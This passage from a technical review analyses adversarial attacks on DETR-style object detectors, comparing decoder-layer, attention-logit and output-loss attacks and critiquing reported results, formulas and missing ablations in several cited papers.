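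For a small step, the output loss changes in proportion to $1 - 0.8\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, it rises a fifth as fast as at $\lambda = 0$. Above $\lambda = 1.25$, each step lowers the output loss while the combined objective rises, so an attacker tracking the combined objective would see steady improvement.

The change is abrupt because PGD steps by the sign of the gradient. For any positive $\lambda$ below 1.25, the signs are $(1, 1)$, and the first pixel moves a full step in the right direction. Just above 1.25, the signs become $(-1, 1)$, and the first pixel moves a full step in the wrong direction.

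The threshold also depends on the size of the output gradient. If saturation has shrunk it to $(0.0001, 0)$, the inner loss dominates at a weight of only 0.000125. A fixed weight is therefore least reliable when the output is saturated, which is when an inner loss seemed most useful. One remedy is to scale both gradients to length 1 before adding them. For plain gradient steps, any inner-loss weight below 1 then keeps the step at least partly in the direction that increases the output loss. Another remedy is to change the weights over time, as *LAFEAT* does when it drops the hidden head.

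Terms within the output loss can also conflict. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) examines models in which one of the margin's two logits has a much larger gradient than the other and dominates the attack. It proposes attacking the two logits separately at first, with restarts, and then switching to the full margin. This also improves the search for an adversarial example without using an inner layer.

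### The limit on what an inner loss can add

Adding an intermediate-layer term to the attack objective cannot raise the highest output loss possible within a given perturbation budget, because the term changes only the search, not the model or the set of allowed images. If an attack using the output alone found that maximum, adding the term could not increase the output loss further.

Under an L-infinity budget, the signs of the output gradient give the fastest increase in output loss at each step if the step is sufficiently small, so adding another gradient can at best match it. An inner loss can therefore help only if the steps are too large for this to hold, rounding has made the output gradient inaccurate, or a step that gains less now leads to a region of higher output loss later. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in a trained detector. The random-start experiments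 by Mądry and colleagues suggest that such regions are rare, but they covered only small classifiers.

The limit on output loss does not directly apply to average precision. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so an attack can raise the total loss by making the detector extremely wrong about one object while it still finds nine others. An attack with a lower total loss, spread across all ten objects, could reduce average precision more. An intermediate-layer loss that disrupts detection across the whole scene might therefore reduce average precision more than an attack on cross-entropy, even without producing a higher output loss. An output loss that caps each object's contribution, such as the margin loss, might do the same.

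To separate these explanations, an experiment needs a run with $\lambda = 0$ and everything else unchanged, including the budget, starting points and number of gradient computations. It also needs an output loss that does not saturate. If the experimenter tuned $\lambda$, they should tune the output attack's step size and loss just as much, and test both attacks on images not used for tuning.

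## White-box experiments with DETR's decoder-layer losses

Nazeri and colleagues tested how well DETR withstands attacks that were already standard for image classifiers. They adapted FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to four versions of the model, then built their own attack using the losses at DETR's decoder layers. They ran all the attacks on the same models and images, so attacks on the output can be compared directly with one that also uses inner layers. The decoder-loss attack did more damage than the plain Carlini–Wagner attack on everyday photographs, but mostly less on driving scenes.

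### One step on the class losses

The decoder-loss attack begins with a single gradient step on the original image $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x\Big(J^{\text{out}}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} J^{(k)}_{\text{cls}}\Big), \qquad \alpha = 0.3.$$

Here $J^{\text{out}}_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy between the model's final class predictions and the true classes, and $J^{(k)}_{\text{cls}}$ is the same loss at decoder layer $k$. Nazeri and colleagues define $N$ as the number of decoder layers, which is six. Taken literally, the sum counts the last layer twice, once as the output and once as layer six.

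FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount, but this step moves each value in proportion to its gradient, so values with more influence on the loss move further. A value moves by a full grey level (1/255) only if its gradient entry is at least 0.013. Nazeri and colleagues do not report how large these gradients are, so the step could be far too faint to see or account for much of the final change.

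They included the step as a safety net. If the longer optimisation that follows finds nothing useful, the image still carries some adversarial change.

### Two hundred steps on labels and boxes

The attack then runs 200 steps of a modified Carlini–Wagner optimisation. Its margin loss uses only the final output, and the inner layers contribute only box losses, so this stage does not directly reward a wrong label at the second or third decoder layer.

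With $\kappa = 0$, the margin loss stops contributing at a tie, but the box losses keep changing the perturbation until they reach their natural limits or the distortion penalty balances them.

That penalty is $\|x_{\text{adv}} - x'\|_2^2$, the squared distance from the image after the opening step, so it leaves out the distance between $x'$ and the clean image. If the opening step has an L2 length of 3 and the main optimisation adds a change of length 4, the penalty is 16. The squared distance from the clean image is 25 if the two changes are at right angles and 49 if they point the same way. Both stages push the image towards errors, so their directions probably overlap to some extent. The penalty also increases if the optimiser undoes the opening step, even where that would bring the image closer to the original.

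A user who cares about visibility would want to measure distortion from $x$, which would take only a small change to the code. The opening step could still serve as the starting point.

### Formulas that cannot be what the code ran

Several formulas in the 2024 preprint would not produce the reported results. The preprint's formula for the opening step has a minus sign in front of the class loss, which would change the image to lower the cross-entropy on the true classes and make the detector more confident in the right answers. The equation given above for this step has the sign that matches its stated purpose. The preprint's formulas for FGSM and PGD have opposite signs, although both use the same symbol for the loss and both attacks are untargeted. At most one of them can be right, yet both attacks lowered average precision in the experiments.

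The margin loss fails in another way, because it is printed in its targeted form with the true label as the target. With $\kappa = 0$, both the loss and its gradient are zero wherever the model already gives the right label. A plain Carlini–Wagner attack on correctly labelled objects would then only keep the distortion at zero, yet in the experiments it cut average precision by about two thirds even at its weakest setting.

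The starting point has a similar problem. The algorithm writes the altered image as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and sets $w$ to zero, which makes every pixel value 0.5. Taken literally, this means that the attack starts from a uniform grey image and that the opening step affects it only through the distortion penalty. The code probably adds $w$ to the value that reproduces $x'$, so that $w = 0$ gives $x'$ itself. The algorithm also returns its image early if the total loss "does not converge", which presumably means the loss has stopped falling.

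None of this casts doubt on the measurements, but implementing the formulas as printed would not reproduce them. Anyone re-implementing the attack would also have to guess how to combine the margins of DETR's 100 slots into one number, and whether "no object" counts as a rival class. If it does, the attack can succeed by making an object disappear. Otherwise, it has to make the model assign the object a different class.

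### Models, data and rival attacks

The four victim models are DETRs with a ResNet-50 or the deeper ResNet-101 backbone, each with and without a modification called DC5. DC5 stops the backbone's last stage from reducing the resolution and spreads out that stage's filters to compensate. This doubles the number of grid cells in each direction, so an image of 640 by 960 pixels gives 2,400 tokens instead of 600. All four models use the original dense attention and don't have the blocked box gradients of the refined Deformable DETR, which are one reason to expect inner losses to help.

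Nazeri and colleagues tested on the 5,000 validation images of COCO and on KITTI, a nine-class set of street scenes photographed from a car. KITTI's official test set has no public labels, so they split the dataset's labelled images three to one, retrained the four models on the larger part for 25 epochs, and tested on the other 1,871 images.

Their versions of FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attack only the class predictions, not the predicted boxes. This is a simple way to adapt a classifier attack to detection, but average precision depends on both outputs.

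The settings also differ in ways that affect the comparison. FGSM changed pixel values by 0.03, 0.05 or 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. PGD ran for ten steps within a limit of 10/255, or about 0.039. Its two $\epsilon$ values, 0.03 and 0.1, are step sizes rather than limits on the total change, because the formula multiplies $\epsilon$ by the sign of the gradient. If the step size and the limit are on the same scale, a step of 0.1 is larger than the whole allowed range, which is 0.078 wide, so each step moves every pixel value to one end of its range.

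The plain Carlini–Wagner attack and the decoder-loss attack both ran for 200 steps. The plain attack fixed the constant $c$ at 1, 3 or 5, without the usual search for the smallest value that works, and the decoder-loss attack used $c = 0.8$. Nazeri and colleagues do not report the weights that their grid search chose for the four loss terms, or the images they used for the search.

### Results on everyday photographs

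The table gives average precision under the strongest setting of each standard attack. Nazeri and colleagues report these scores as fractions, so the 44.9 below is 0.449 in their paper.

| Data and model | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, step 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner, c = 5 | Decoder-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, R50 | 42.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| COCO, R50-DC5 | 43.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
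| COCO, R101 | 43.5 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| COCO, R101-DC5 | 44.9 | 20.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| KITTI, R50 | 37.8 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| KITTI, R50-DC5 | 35.2 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| KITTI, R101 | 36.7 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| KITTI, R101-DC5 | 38.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

On COCO, the decoder-loss attack beat the plain Carlini–Wagner attack on all four models. The largest gap was on R101-DC5, where it reduced average precision to 3.4, compared with 8.7 for Carlini–Wagner. On R50 the gap was only 0.3 points, too small to mean much from a single run. PGD did better than the decoder-loss attack on the two models without DC5 and worse on the two with it. Encoder attention later proved much more vulnerable, when Jayasundara and colleagues attacked it and reduced R50's average precision to 0.97.

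Average recall fell less steeply than average precision. On R101-DC5, the decoder-loss attack cut average recall from 60.4 to 11.2, or 19% of its clean value, and average precision to 8% of its clean value. The model therefore still produced some correct boxes, and part of the drop in average precision probably came from false boxes that ranked above them.

The measured gain over Carlini–Wagner doesn't show that the decoder-loss attack is more efficient. A larger $c$ lets the plain attack distort the image more, and average precision was still falling as $c$ rose. On R50, it fell from 13.5 at $c = 1$ to 10.5 at $c = 3$ and 8.7 at $c = 5$. A slightly larger $c$ would probably have closed the 0.3-point gap on R50. It is unknown how much further the plain attack could have lowered average precision on the other models.

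The decoder-loss attack's $c = 0.8$ can't be compared directly with $c = 5$ because the two values belong to different objectives. The decoder-loss attack has additional terms that push against the distortion penalty, and the penalty has its own weight. Unless those other weights are known, a small $c$ doesn't indicate the size of the final change.

Nazeri and colleagues judge visibility from sample pictures and report no norms for any attack. They describe their changes as similar in strength to those of Carlini–Wagner and much less visible than those of PGD. The difference from PGD is not surprising, because PGD has no penalty for distortion within its budget, and with a step of 0.1 it ends with nearly every pixel value at the limit. An attack with a distortion penalty stops adding distortion when the penalty outweighs the gain. Showing an advantage for the decoder losses would require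 giving PGD a smaller budget, matched to the other attack's distortion, and comparing the damage. Converting between the two kinds of limit takes some care, since one restricts each pixel and the other restricts the total.

PGD also had only 10 gradient steps, compared with 200 for the other attack. The results suggest that it had not converged, at least with a step size of 0.03. On R50-DC5, PGD with that step size reduced average precision to 9.4 using the model's own gradients. Images made by the same attack on R50 reduced R50-DC5's average precision to about 7.9, a figure calculated from the transfer results. Both sets of images were within the same perturbation limit, so the white-box run had missed stronger adversarial images. More steps, restarts or a different output loss might have found them.

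### Several changes at once

Nazeri and colleagues' decoder-loss attack differs from the plain Carlini–Wagner attack in at least four ways. It adds the opening step, box losses at the final output, and box losses at the earlier decoder layers, and it tunes the weights of the objective. Only the class losses in the opening step and the box losses at the earlier decoder layers come from inner layers. The preprint has no ablation (runs that each leave out one component), so the gain on COCO could come from any of these changes or from several together.

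The most obvious rival explanation is the box losses at the final output. Average precision falls when boxes shift, even if the labels stay right, so an attack that tries to move boxes can lower the score in a way that a class-only attack can't, without using an inner layer. Nazeri and colleagues report only the average over all ten IoU thresholds. Separate scores at 0.50 and 0.75 would have provided some evidence, because the score at 0.75 would have fallen much more than the score at 0.50 if the attack worked mainly by shifting boxes slightly.

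Even a run that dropped the earlier layers' losses would not show whether those losses help. Suppose that the box losses at all six decoder layers had the same gradient $g$. If the objective counts the last layer twice, the box losses contribute $7g$ to the attack's gradient, compared with $g$ in an attack on the final boxes alone. The two attacks would then differ only in the weight on the boxes, and an attacker could get the same result from the output alone by making the box weight seven times as large. A fair ablation would therefore have to retune the box weight after removing the inner layers.

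The pattern across the four models also fits poorly with an explanation based on depth. The gain over Carlini–Wagner was 0.3 points on R50 and 2.5 on R101, but 3.4 and 5.3 on their DC5 versions. All four models have the same six-layer decoder with the same kind of prediction heads, so an attacker can use the same inner losses on each. DC5 changes the grid of tokens that the decoder reads from. Nazeri and colleagues write that dilation has no obvious effect on robustness, which fits the results for PGD and Carlini–Wagner but not those for their own attack on COCO, where the DC5 models began with higher scores and ended with lower ones.

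Box losses may be more effective with a finer grid because the model locates objects more precisely and so has more precision to lose. Or perhaps the grid search for the loss weights used a DC5 model, and the weights suited the other models less well. Both explanations are guesses, but both could hold even if the inner layers supply nothing that the final boxes could not.

### Weaker results on driving scenes

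The advantage disappeared on KITTI. The decoder-loss attack left 6.1 to 7.5 points of average precision, while PGD with the longer step left 2.3 to 3.4. The plain Carlini–Wagner attack was stronger than the decoder-loss attack on every model at $c = 3$ and $c = 5$. The two were about level only at $c = 1$, where the plain attack did better on R50, they tied on R50-DC5, and the decoder-loss attack did slightly better on the ResNet-101 models.

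The decoder-loss attack looks even weaker on average recall, which it reduced less than Carlini–Wagner at $c = 1$ did on all four models. On three of them, a single FGSM step of 0.1 reduced recall at least as much as the decoder-loss attack, although that step changes each pixel by far more than PGD's limit allows.

Nazeri and colleagues call the KITTI results comparable to those of Carlini–Wagner and say that their perturbations are smaller than PGD's. That may be true, but without perturbation norms it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from using smaller perturbations. By the same reasoning, larger perturbations could explain the good results on COCO.

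The KITTI models, like the COCO models, had prediction heads at every decoder layer. If inner-layer losses generally gave the optimiser better directions, they should have helped on KITTI too. One possible explanation is that the weights came from a grid search on COCO and did not suit a model retrained on other data. This is plausible because Nazeri and colleagues list one value of $c$ and one value of $\alpha$ for both datasets. If so, the attack needs retuning for each victim model, whereas PGD worked on both datasets with the same settings.

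### A look at the encoder's attention

Nazeri and colleagues also drew the attention map of the last encoder layer for a sample COCO image. The highlighted region covered the whole object in the clean image and shrank under PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The highlights were faintest under the researchers' own attack. They conclude that attention gives DETR no special protection against adversarial changes.

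The average precision scores support that conclusion well enough without the pictures. The map is more interesting for how the attack reached the encoder. The attack's losses are applied to the decoder and the output, with no term for encoder attention, so the encoder changed only because its input pixels changed. This fits the idea that decoder-layer losses harm the model through the tokens that all decoder layers share. But PGD and plain Carlini–Wagner also disturbed the encoder using only output losses, and one example is not enough to establish whether decoder losses generally disturb it more.

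A fainter map also does not necessarily mean a worse detector. Across the full COCO validation set, PGD damaged two of the four models more than the decoder-loss attack did.

### Transfer within the DETR family and beyond it

So far the attacker has had full access to the victim. Nazeri and colleagues also built adversarial images on one model and tried them on others, including Faster R-CNN, an older convolutional detector that proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. They report the outcome as a transfer rate. For images built on surrogate $n$ and used against victim $m$, it is

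$$TR_{m,n} = \frac{AP^{m}_{\text{clean}} - AP^{m}_{\text{adv}(n)}}{AP^{n}_{\text{clean}} - AP^{n}_{\text{adv}(n)}}.$$

The rate is the victim's drop in average precision divided by the surrogate's drop on the same images. A rate of 50% means the victim loses half as many points as the surrogate.

The ratio measures how much of an attack's effect carries over, not how much damage the attack does. An attack that lowers the surrogate's score by 10 points and the victim's by 8 has a rate of 80%. Another that lowers them by 30 and 18 points has a rate of only 60% but does more than twice the damage to the victim. Multiplying each rate by the number of points the surrogate lost gives the number the victim lost. The next table shows the victim's lost points for images built on R50 with COCO, with the transfer rates in brackets.

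| Attack built on R50 | R50 itself | R50-DC5 | R101 | R101-DC5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.05 | 12.7 | 12.3 (96.8%) | 9.1 (71.8%) | 8.3 (65.3%) | 8.5 (66.9%) |
| PGD, step 0.03 | 32.5 | 35.4 (109.0%) | 34.5 (106.2%) | 35.5 (109.3%) | 17.8 (54.8%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, c = 3 | 31.5 | 31.2 (99.1%) | 28.2 (89.5%) | 25.2 (80.0%) | 21.0 (66.7%) |
| Decoder-loss attack | 33.6 | 33.4 (99.5%) | 32.2 (95.8%) | 29.3 (87.1%) | 14.6 (43.5%) |

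The decoder-loss attack transferred well within the DETR family, lowering the other three models' scores by 29.3 to 33.4 points, 2 to 4 points more than Carlini–Wagner at $c = 3$. PGD was stronger than both. The decoder-loss attack was still considerably stronger with access to the victim model. R101-DC5 scored 15.6 points on images built on R50 and 3.4 on images built on R101-DC5 itself.

PGD's rates above 100% largely reflect the victim models' higher clean scores. PGD took R50 from 42.0 to 9.5. If the same images had also taken R101-DC5 from its clean score of 44.9 to 9.5, that model would have lost 35.4 points, or 109% of R50's loss. The measured rate is 109.3%, so PGD brought the two models to about the same low score.

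The decoder-loss attack lowered Faster R-CNN's score by about 15 points and plain Carlini–Wagner lowered it by about 21, even though the decoder-loss attack had done slightly more damage to the surrogate. Nazeri and colleagues expected this because their attack relies on losses specific to DETR, and Faster R-CNN has no decoder layers. Their explanation is reasonable, since an image tuned to disrupt the predicted boxes at every decoder layer may exploit quirks of that decoder, and the two detectors share only one major component, the backbone.

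Perturbation size could also explain why Carlini–Wagner transferred better than the decoder-loss attack, if Carlini–Wagner at $c = 3$ changed the images more. PGD used only the output's class loss, yet its transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 54.8%, also well below Carlini–Wagner's 66.7%, so attacks on the output alone can evidently depend heavily on the surrogate too.

Nazeri and colleagues single out FGSM as the best attack for transferring from DETR to Faster R-CNN and suggest that a single step may rely less on gradients specific to DETR. FGSM does have the highest rate in the last column of the table, at 66.9%, but this ratio is misleading because FGSM had done little harm to R50. Faster R-CNN lost only 8.5 points under FGSM, the smallest loss of the four. The pattern was similar for the three other surrogates on COCO, with losses of about 9 points from FGSM and 19 to 23 from Carlini–Wagner.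 On KITTI, where Faster R-CNN started from 55.3 after retraining, FGSM again had the highest rate, but images built on R50 lowered the score by 18 points with FGSM, 24 with Carlini–Wagner and 26 with PGD. An attacker who wants to break a convolutional detector would do better with either of the iterative attacks.

Because transfer was limited, Nazeri and colleagues proposed combining detectors of different designs as a defence. This is less reassuring than the transfer rates suggest, since multi-step attacks built without any knowledge of Faster R-CNN still lowered its score on COCO by 15 to 23 points.

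They tested the transfer of their own attack only on COCO and only from R50, the model on which it had the smallest white-box advantage over Carlini–Wagner. The advantage was largest on the DC5 models, where the extra damage may have come from perturbations that harm any detector or from ones that work only on those models. A transfer test from R101-DC5 to R101 and Faster R-CNN, at matched distortion, would help distinguish these explanations.

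## Experiments that attack attention and features directly

Nazeri and colleagues combined inner-layer losses with an output loss, so it was hard to tell what the inner losses contributed. Jayasundara and colleagues used no output loss. Their attack changes the image only to push the attention logits in a detection transformer's encoder towards a corrupted target. It still lowered the average precision of DETR-R50 on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97, further than any attack in Nazeri and colleagues' tests. An inner-layer loss can therefore disable a detector on its own. It is less clear whether it does so better than a good output loss would, and whether the corrupted attention is what breaks the detector.

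### An attack with no detection loss

The attack corrupts the attention of the tokens inside the boxes that the model detects with a confidence above 0.5 on the clean image. It normally acts on the last encoder layer. The target follows one of the four rules described earlier: dispersion (equal logits), re-ranking (reversed order), permutation (a shuffle) or peak suppression (the peak moved to the least-attended position). PGD then takes ten steps towards the target, keeping the total change to each pixel value within 8/255.

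Jayasundara and colleagues tested each rule on the 5,000 COCO validation images. The table gives average precision for DETR-R50, which has dense attention, and for DINO, which uses the large transformer Swin-L as its backbone.

| Model | Clean image | Random noise | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Peak suppression | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 2.58 |
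| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 1.59 | 9.22 |

All four rules severely damage both models, while random noise within the same limit lowers their scores by at most 2.2 points. Dispersion works best against DETR, reducing its score to 0.97, and re-ranking works best against DINO-Swin-L, reducing its score to 1.44. An attacker who chose dispersion after testing DETR would have reduced DINO-Swin-L's score only to 4.73.

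The two kinds of attention may explain the difference. In DETR, dispersion makes an object's token draw equally on the whole picture, most of which is usually background. In DINO, each head samples only 16 points, many of them close to the token, so equal weights still give an average of the object's own surroundings. Re-ranking and peak suppression instead put the most weight on the point the model had used least, which is likely to be more harmful when all the points are nearby.

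### Why the loss acts on logits

The dispersion attack on DETR-R50 was much weaker when its loss acted on the attention weights instead of the logits. The gap was similar for re-ranking, with 7.45 points remaining instead of 1.28.

Part of the reason is the saturation described earlier, where the derivative of a weight near 1 is almost zero. PGD's steps don't depend on the overall size of the gradient, but saturation also changes the balance between tokens. Suppose one token puts 0.9999 of its attention in one place and another puts 0.5 in one place and spreads the rest thinly. With a squared loss on the weights and a target of uniform attention, the derivative for the top logit is about 0.0002 for the first token and 0.25 for the second. The first token therefore has almost no influence on the attack, even though its attention is the most concentrated and has to change the most to become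 uniform. With a squared loss on the logits, the derivative is proportional to the distance from the target, so the same token has a large influence.

Attacking attention logits goes back to *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022), which used adversarial patches. A patch is a small, visible square whose pixels the attacker can set to any value. The loss raises the logits between every query and the key of the token under the patch, so that the model attends to the patch instead of the objects. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced one vision transformer's accuracy to 0%, and patches also brought DETR's average precision below 3. *Patch-Fool* (2022), from the same month, attacked image classifiers in a similar way, but applied its loss to the attention weights after the softmax.

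Patch attacks of this kind suit dense attention, where every token attends to the same keys. In deformable attention, each token samples its own few points, so one patch cannot capture the attention of every token. Jayasundara and colleagues avoid this problem by spreading a faint change over the whole image to corrupt the attention the model already has. They describe their attack as the first on object detectors to optimise encoder attention directly while keeping the change faint. For image classifiers, *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, by Zheng, Li and Liu, had already combined a classification loss with one that disperses attention in every layer.

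Lovisotto and colleagues also explain why an output attack might miss weaknesses in attention. Changing a token's features alters an attention layer's output through both the value vectors and the attention weights. They compared the gradients through each on a natural image. In most vision transformers they examined, and in the inner layers of DETR's encoder, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An output attack that follows the combined gradient therefore works mainly through the values and treats attention as almost fixed. A loss on the attention logits doesn't have this bias, so it could find damaging images that an output attack would miss.

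This is a better argument for an inner-layer loss than saturation at the model's output, because replacing the cross-entropy with a margin loss can avoid output saturation but doesn't change a softmax inside the network. But the measurement covers only the start of an attack on one clean image, and the gradient through attention may grow as the image changes.

### Which encoder layer to attack

Jayasundara and colleagues ran the dispersion attack on each of DETR-R50's six encoder layers in turn, with the same budget and number of steps. This is the most direct evidence on where to place an attention loss. The table lists their results alongside two measurements that Lovisotto and colleagues made on DETR's encoder. The first is the size of the gradient through the attention weights relative to the gradient through the values. The second is the largest singular value of the matrix that turns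 pairs of tokens into logits, which indicates how strongly a change in the tokens can move the logits.

| Encoder layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision after attacking this layer | 3.60 | 4.61 | 7.36 | 3.36 | 2.57 | 0.97 |
| Gradient through weights, relative to values | 0.188 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.074 | 0.112 |
| Largest singular value | 7.9 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 29.3 |

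Attacking the third layer leaves more than seven times as much average precision as attacking the sixth, though it still removes 83% of the clean score. Only the choice of layer changed between runs, so it explains the difference, apart from any variation between random starts.

Jayasundara and colleagues attribute the strength of attacks on the last layer to its output going straight to the decoder. Corruption in an earlier layer first passes through the layers above it, which may undo some of it. This fits the steady improvement from layer 3 to layer 6, but it also predicts that layer 1 is the worst layer to attack, and attacks on layer 1 work better than attacks on layers 2 and 3. Perhaps the first layer is easier to control because less of the network lies between it and the pixels. Checking this would require knowing how close each attack came to its target. An attack on layer 3 might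 fail to corrupt that layer's attention, or it might corrupt the attention but have little effect on the output, and average precision alone cannot distinguish the two.

In Lovisotto and colleagues' measurements, with layer 1 left out, the attack's strength follows the relative gradient through the weights exactly, and both are highest in layer 6 and lowest in layer 3. Corrupting attention seems to do more harm in layers where attention responds more to its input. The singular values, which are much larger in layers 4 to 6 than in layers 1 to 3, fit the attack's strength more loosely. Either match could be a coincidence, because there are only six layers and the gradients come from a single image.

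Attacking all six layers together left 1.03 points, almost the same as attacking the last layer alone, so summing losses over the encoder gained nothing over the best single layer. The combined loss could still be useful to an attacker who does not know which layer is best, because on this model it left only 0.06 points more than the best layer and 6.3 fewer than the worst.

The experiment covers only one model and one rule, and it has no run with a loss on the backbone, the decoder or the final output. It shows where in DETR's encoder an attention loss works best, but not whether a loss there works better than one on the output.

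### The comparison with AFOG

For that question, Jayasundara and colleagues rely on earlier results. They list eleven other attacks, but they took all the baseline scores from the paper on one of them, AFOG, which had copied most of the others from earlier publications. Many of the eleven attacks built their images on a different model, and the patch attack of Lovisotto and colleagues, listed with a score of 21.0, has a different kind of limit. Jayasundara and colleagues discuss the attack by Nazeri and colleagues as related work but leave it out of the numerical comparison. Only AFOG used the same pixel limit and number of steps, so it is the only baseline that is very useful for comparison.

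AFOG stands for Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, built it as a variant of PGD. The altered image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x + A \odot P\big),$$

where $P$ is the perturbation, $A$ holds a weight for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. $P$ starts as random noise and $A$ starts at 1 everywhere. At every step the attack updates both, which lets it concentrate the change on the parts of the image where it does the most harm.

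AFOG is an output attack, although its name, its "attention map" and the abstract's mention of "two types of feature loss" make it sound like an inner-layer attack. The conclusion gives the box loss and the class loss as examples of the feature losses, and Yahn and colleagues compute both from the model's predictions. An implementation that used DETR's entire training loss would also include the auxiliary decoder losses, but the paper describes no such terms. The attention map $A$ weights pixels and has no connection to the model's attention layers. AFOG also works on convolutional detectors, which have no attention layers. Here too the printed signs disagree, with the equations adding the gradient and the pseudocode subtracting it.

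AFOG uses only the output, so its scores of 4.1 on DETR-R50 and 7.3 on DINO-Swin-L are a suitable baseline for an attention loss. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack did better on both models, and on DETR-R50 it beat AFOG's full-strength score even with half the steps or a quarter of the pixel limit. However, they compared it only with standard AFOG, while Yahn and colleagues had also tested AFOG-V, which uses an empty list of objects as its target so that the loss pushes the model to detect nothing. In the next table, the dispersion column comes from Jayasundara and colleagues and the two AFOG columns from Yahn and colleagues. All models below the second row are versions of DINO with different backbones.

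| Model | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

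On all six DINO models, AFOG-V did more damage than the dispersion attack. It left the models with an average of 2.5 points, compared with 5.7 for dispersion and 7.2 for standard AFOG. Changing the output loss strengthened the attack more than switching from standard AFOG to an attention loss. One likely reason is that standard AFOG attacks the predictions the model made on the clean image. If one of DINO's 900 queries stops detecting an object, another may detect it instead. AFOG-V suppresses all 900 at once.

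The attention attack keeps its lead on both DETR models and on DINO-Swin-L. On the DETR models, it left less than 1 point, while the two AFOG versions left between 4.1 and 5.2. On DINO-Swin-L, re-ranking and peak suppression left 1.44 and 1.59, compared with 2.4 for AFOG-V. Jayasundara and colleagues did not report re-ranking results for the other five DINO models, where re-ranking might also beat AFOG-V.

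Nobody has run all of these attacks in one program with equally careful tuning. Yahn and colleagues say they used COCO's test-dev split and Jayasundara and colleagues name the validation split, but they probably used the same images, since both report 5,000 images and the same clean scores. A more serious gap is that nobody has run a strong output attack for longer, with restarts and several losses. The results on DETR are the best evidence so far that an attack using an attention loss finds something that one using an output loss misses, and the measurements by Lovisotto and colleagues suggest why it might.

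Yahn and colleagues tested the effect of their pixel weights separately and found that adding them improved the attack by 15.1% on average and by 30.6% on InternImage. If the 30.6% is the relative drop in average precision, plain PGD on the same two output losses would have reduced InternImage from 56.9 points to about 10.5, which would account for most of the damage.

### Whether corrupted attention is the cause

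Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself. They reason that their four rules corrupt attention in very different ways, yet detection collapses under all of them but not under random noise.

The random-noise test is a weak control because it only shows that an unoptimised change of this size does little harm. A better control would optimise something else in the same encoder layer, such as the distance between the clean and altered token features, with the same limit on the size of the change and the same number of steps. If that attack also brought DETR-R50 below 3 points, attention would have no special role.

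The attack can only change pixels, so it cannot change attention alone. A pixel change reaches the last encoder layer's logits through the backbone and five earlier layers, and on the way it alters the tokens themselves, including the value vectors and the content that the residual connections carry forward. The detector might fail because its tokens no longer describe the objects, with the corrupted attention as a symptom. The effects on attention and token features are especially hard to separate in deformable attention, where the logits are a linear function of the token's own features, so a loss on the logits is a feature loss in particular directions.

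Yahn and colleagues plotted the attention in DETR-R50's last encoder layer under AFOG. In an image of an elephant, a point on the animal first attends to the rest of it, but this pattern is gone by the eighth step. In two images where AFOG failed, the pattern survived. Attention and detection evidently tend to break down together, but these pictures also don't show whether one causes the other or damaged tokens cause both.

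Two interventions inside the network could settle whether corrupted attention causes the detection failures. The first would run the detector on a clean image but overwrite the object tokens' attention with the corrupted rows. The second would run it on the attacked image but restore the clean attention weights. If attention is the cause, the first should ruin detection and the second should largely repair it. Jayasundara and colleagues report neither experiment and leave the question of how corrupted attention affects the predictions to future work. The results might be mixed, because a decoder can manage without encoder attention if it has learned to. When Carion and colleagues trained a DETR with no encoder, it lost only 3.9 points.

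### How an attack spreads through a vision transformer

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, did intervene, though in an image classifier. They studied ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, that classifies an image using a class token, which gathers information from the image patches. Their main attack changes the input until its final class-token features match those of a randomly chosen guide image.

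In 500 pairs of clean and attacked images, the two versions' class token features were very similar in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8, and separated sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the attacked image's features came to resemble the guide image's. The patch tokens showed a similar pattern. Even in late layers, features measured after the residual connections stayed closer to the clean ones than the output of the attention step did.

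The attack's design partly explains this pattern. Its loss acts on the final features, so those features had to change a lot for the attack to succeed. An attack on an early layer could produce a different pattern. The measurements also record only which changes accompany a wrong answer, so a large change in late layers does not mean that the error starts there.

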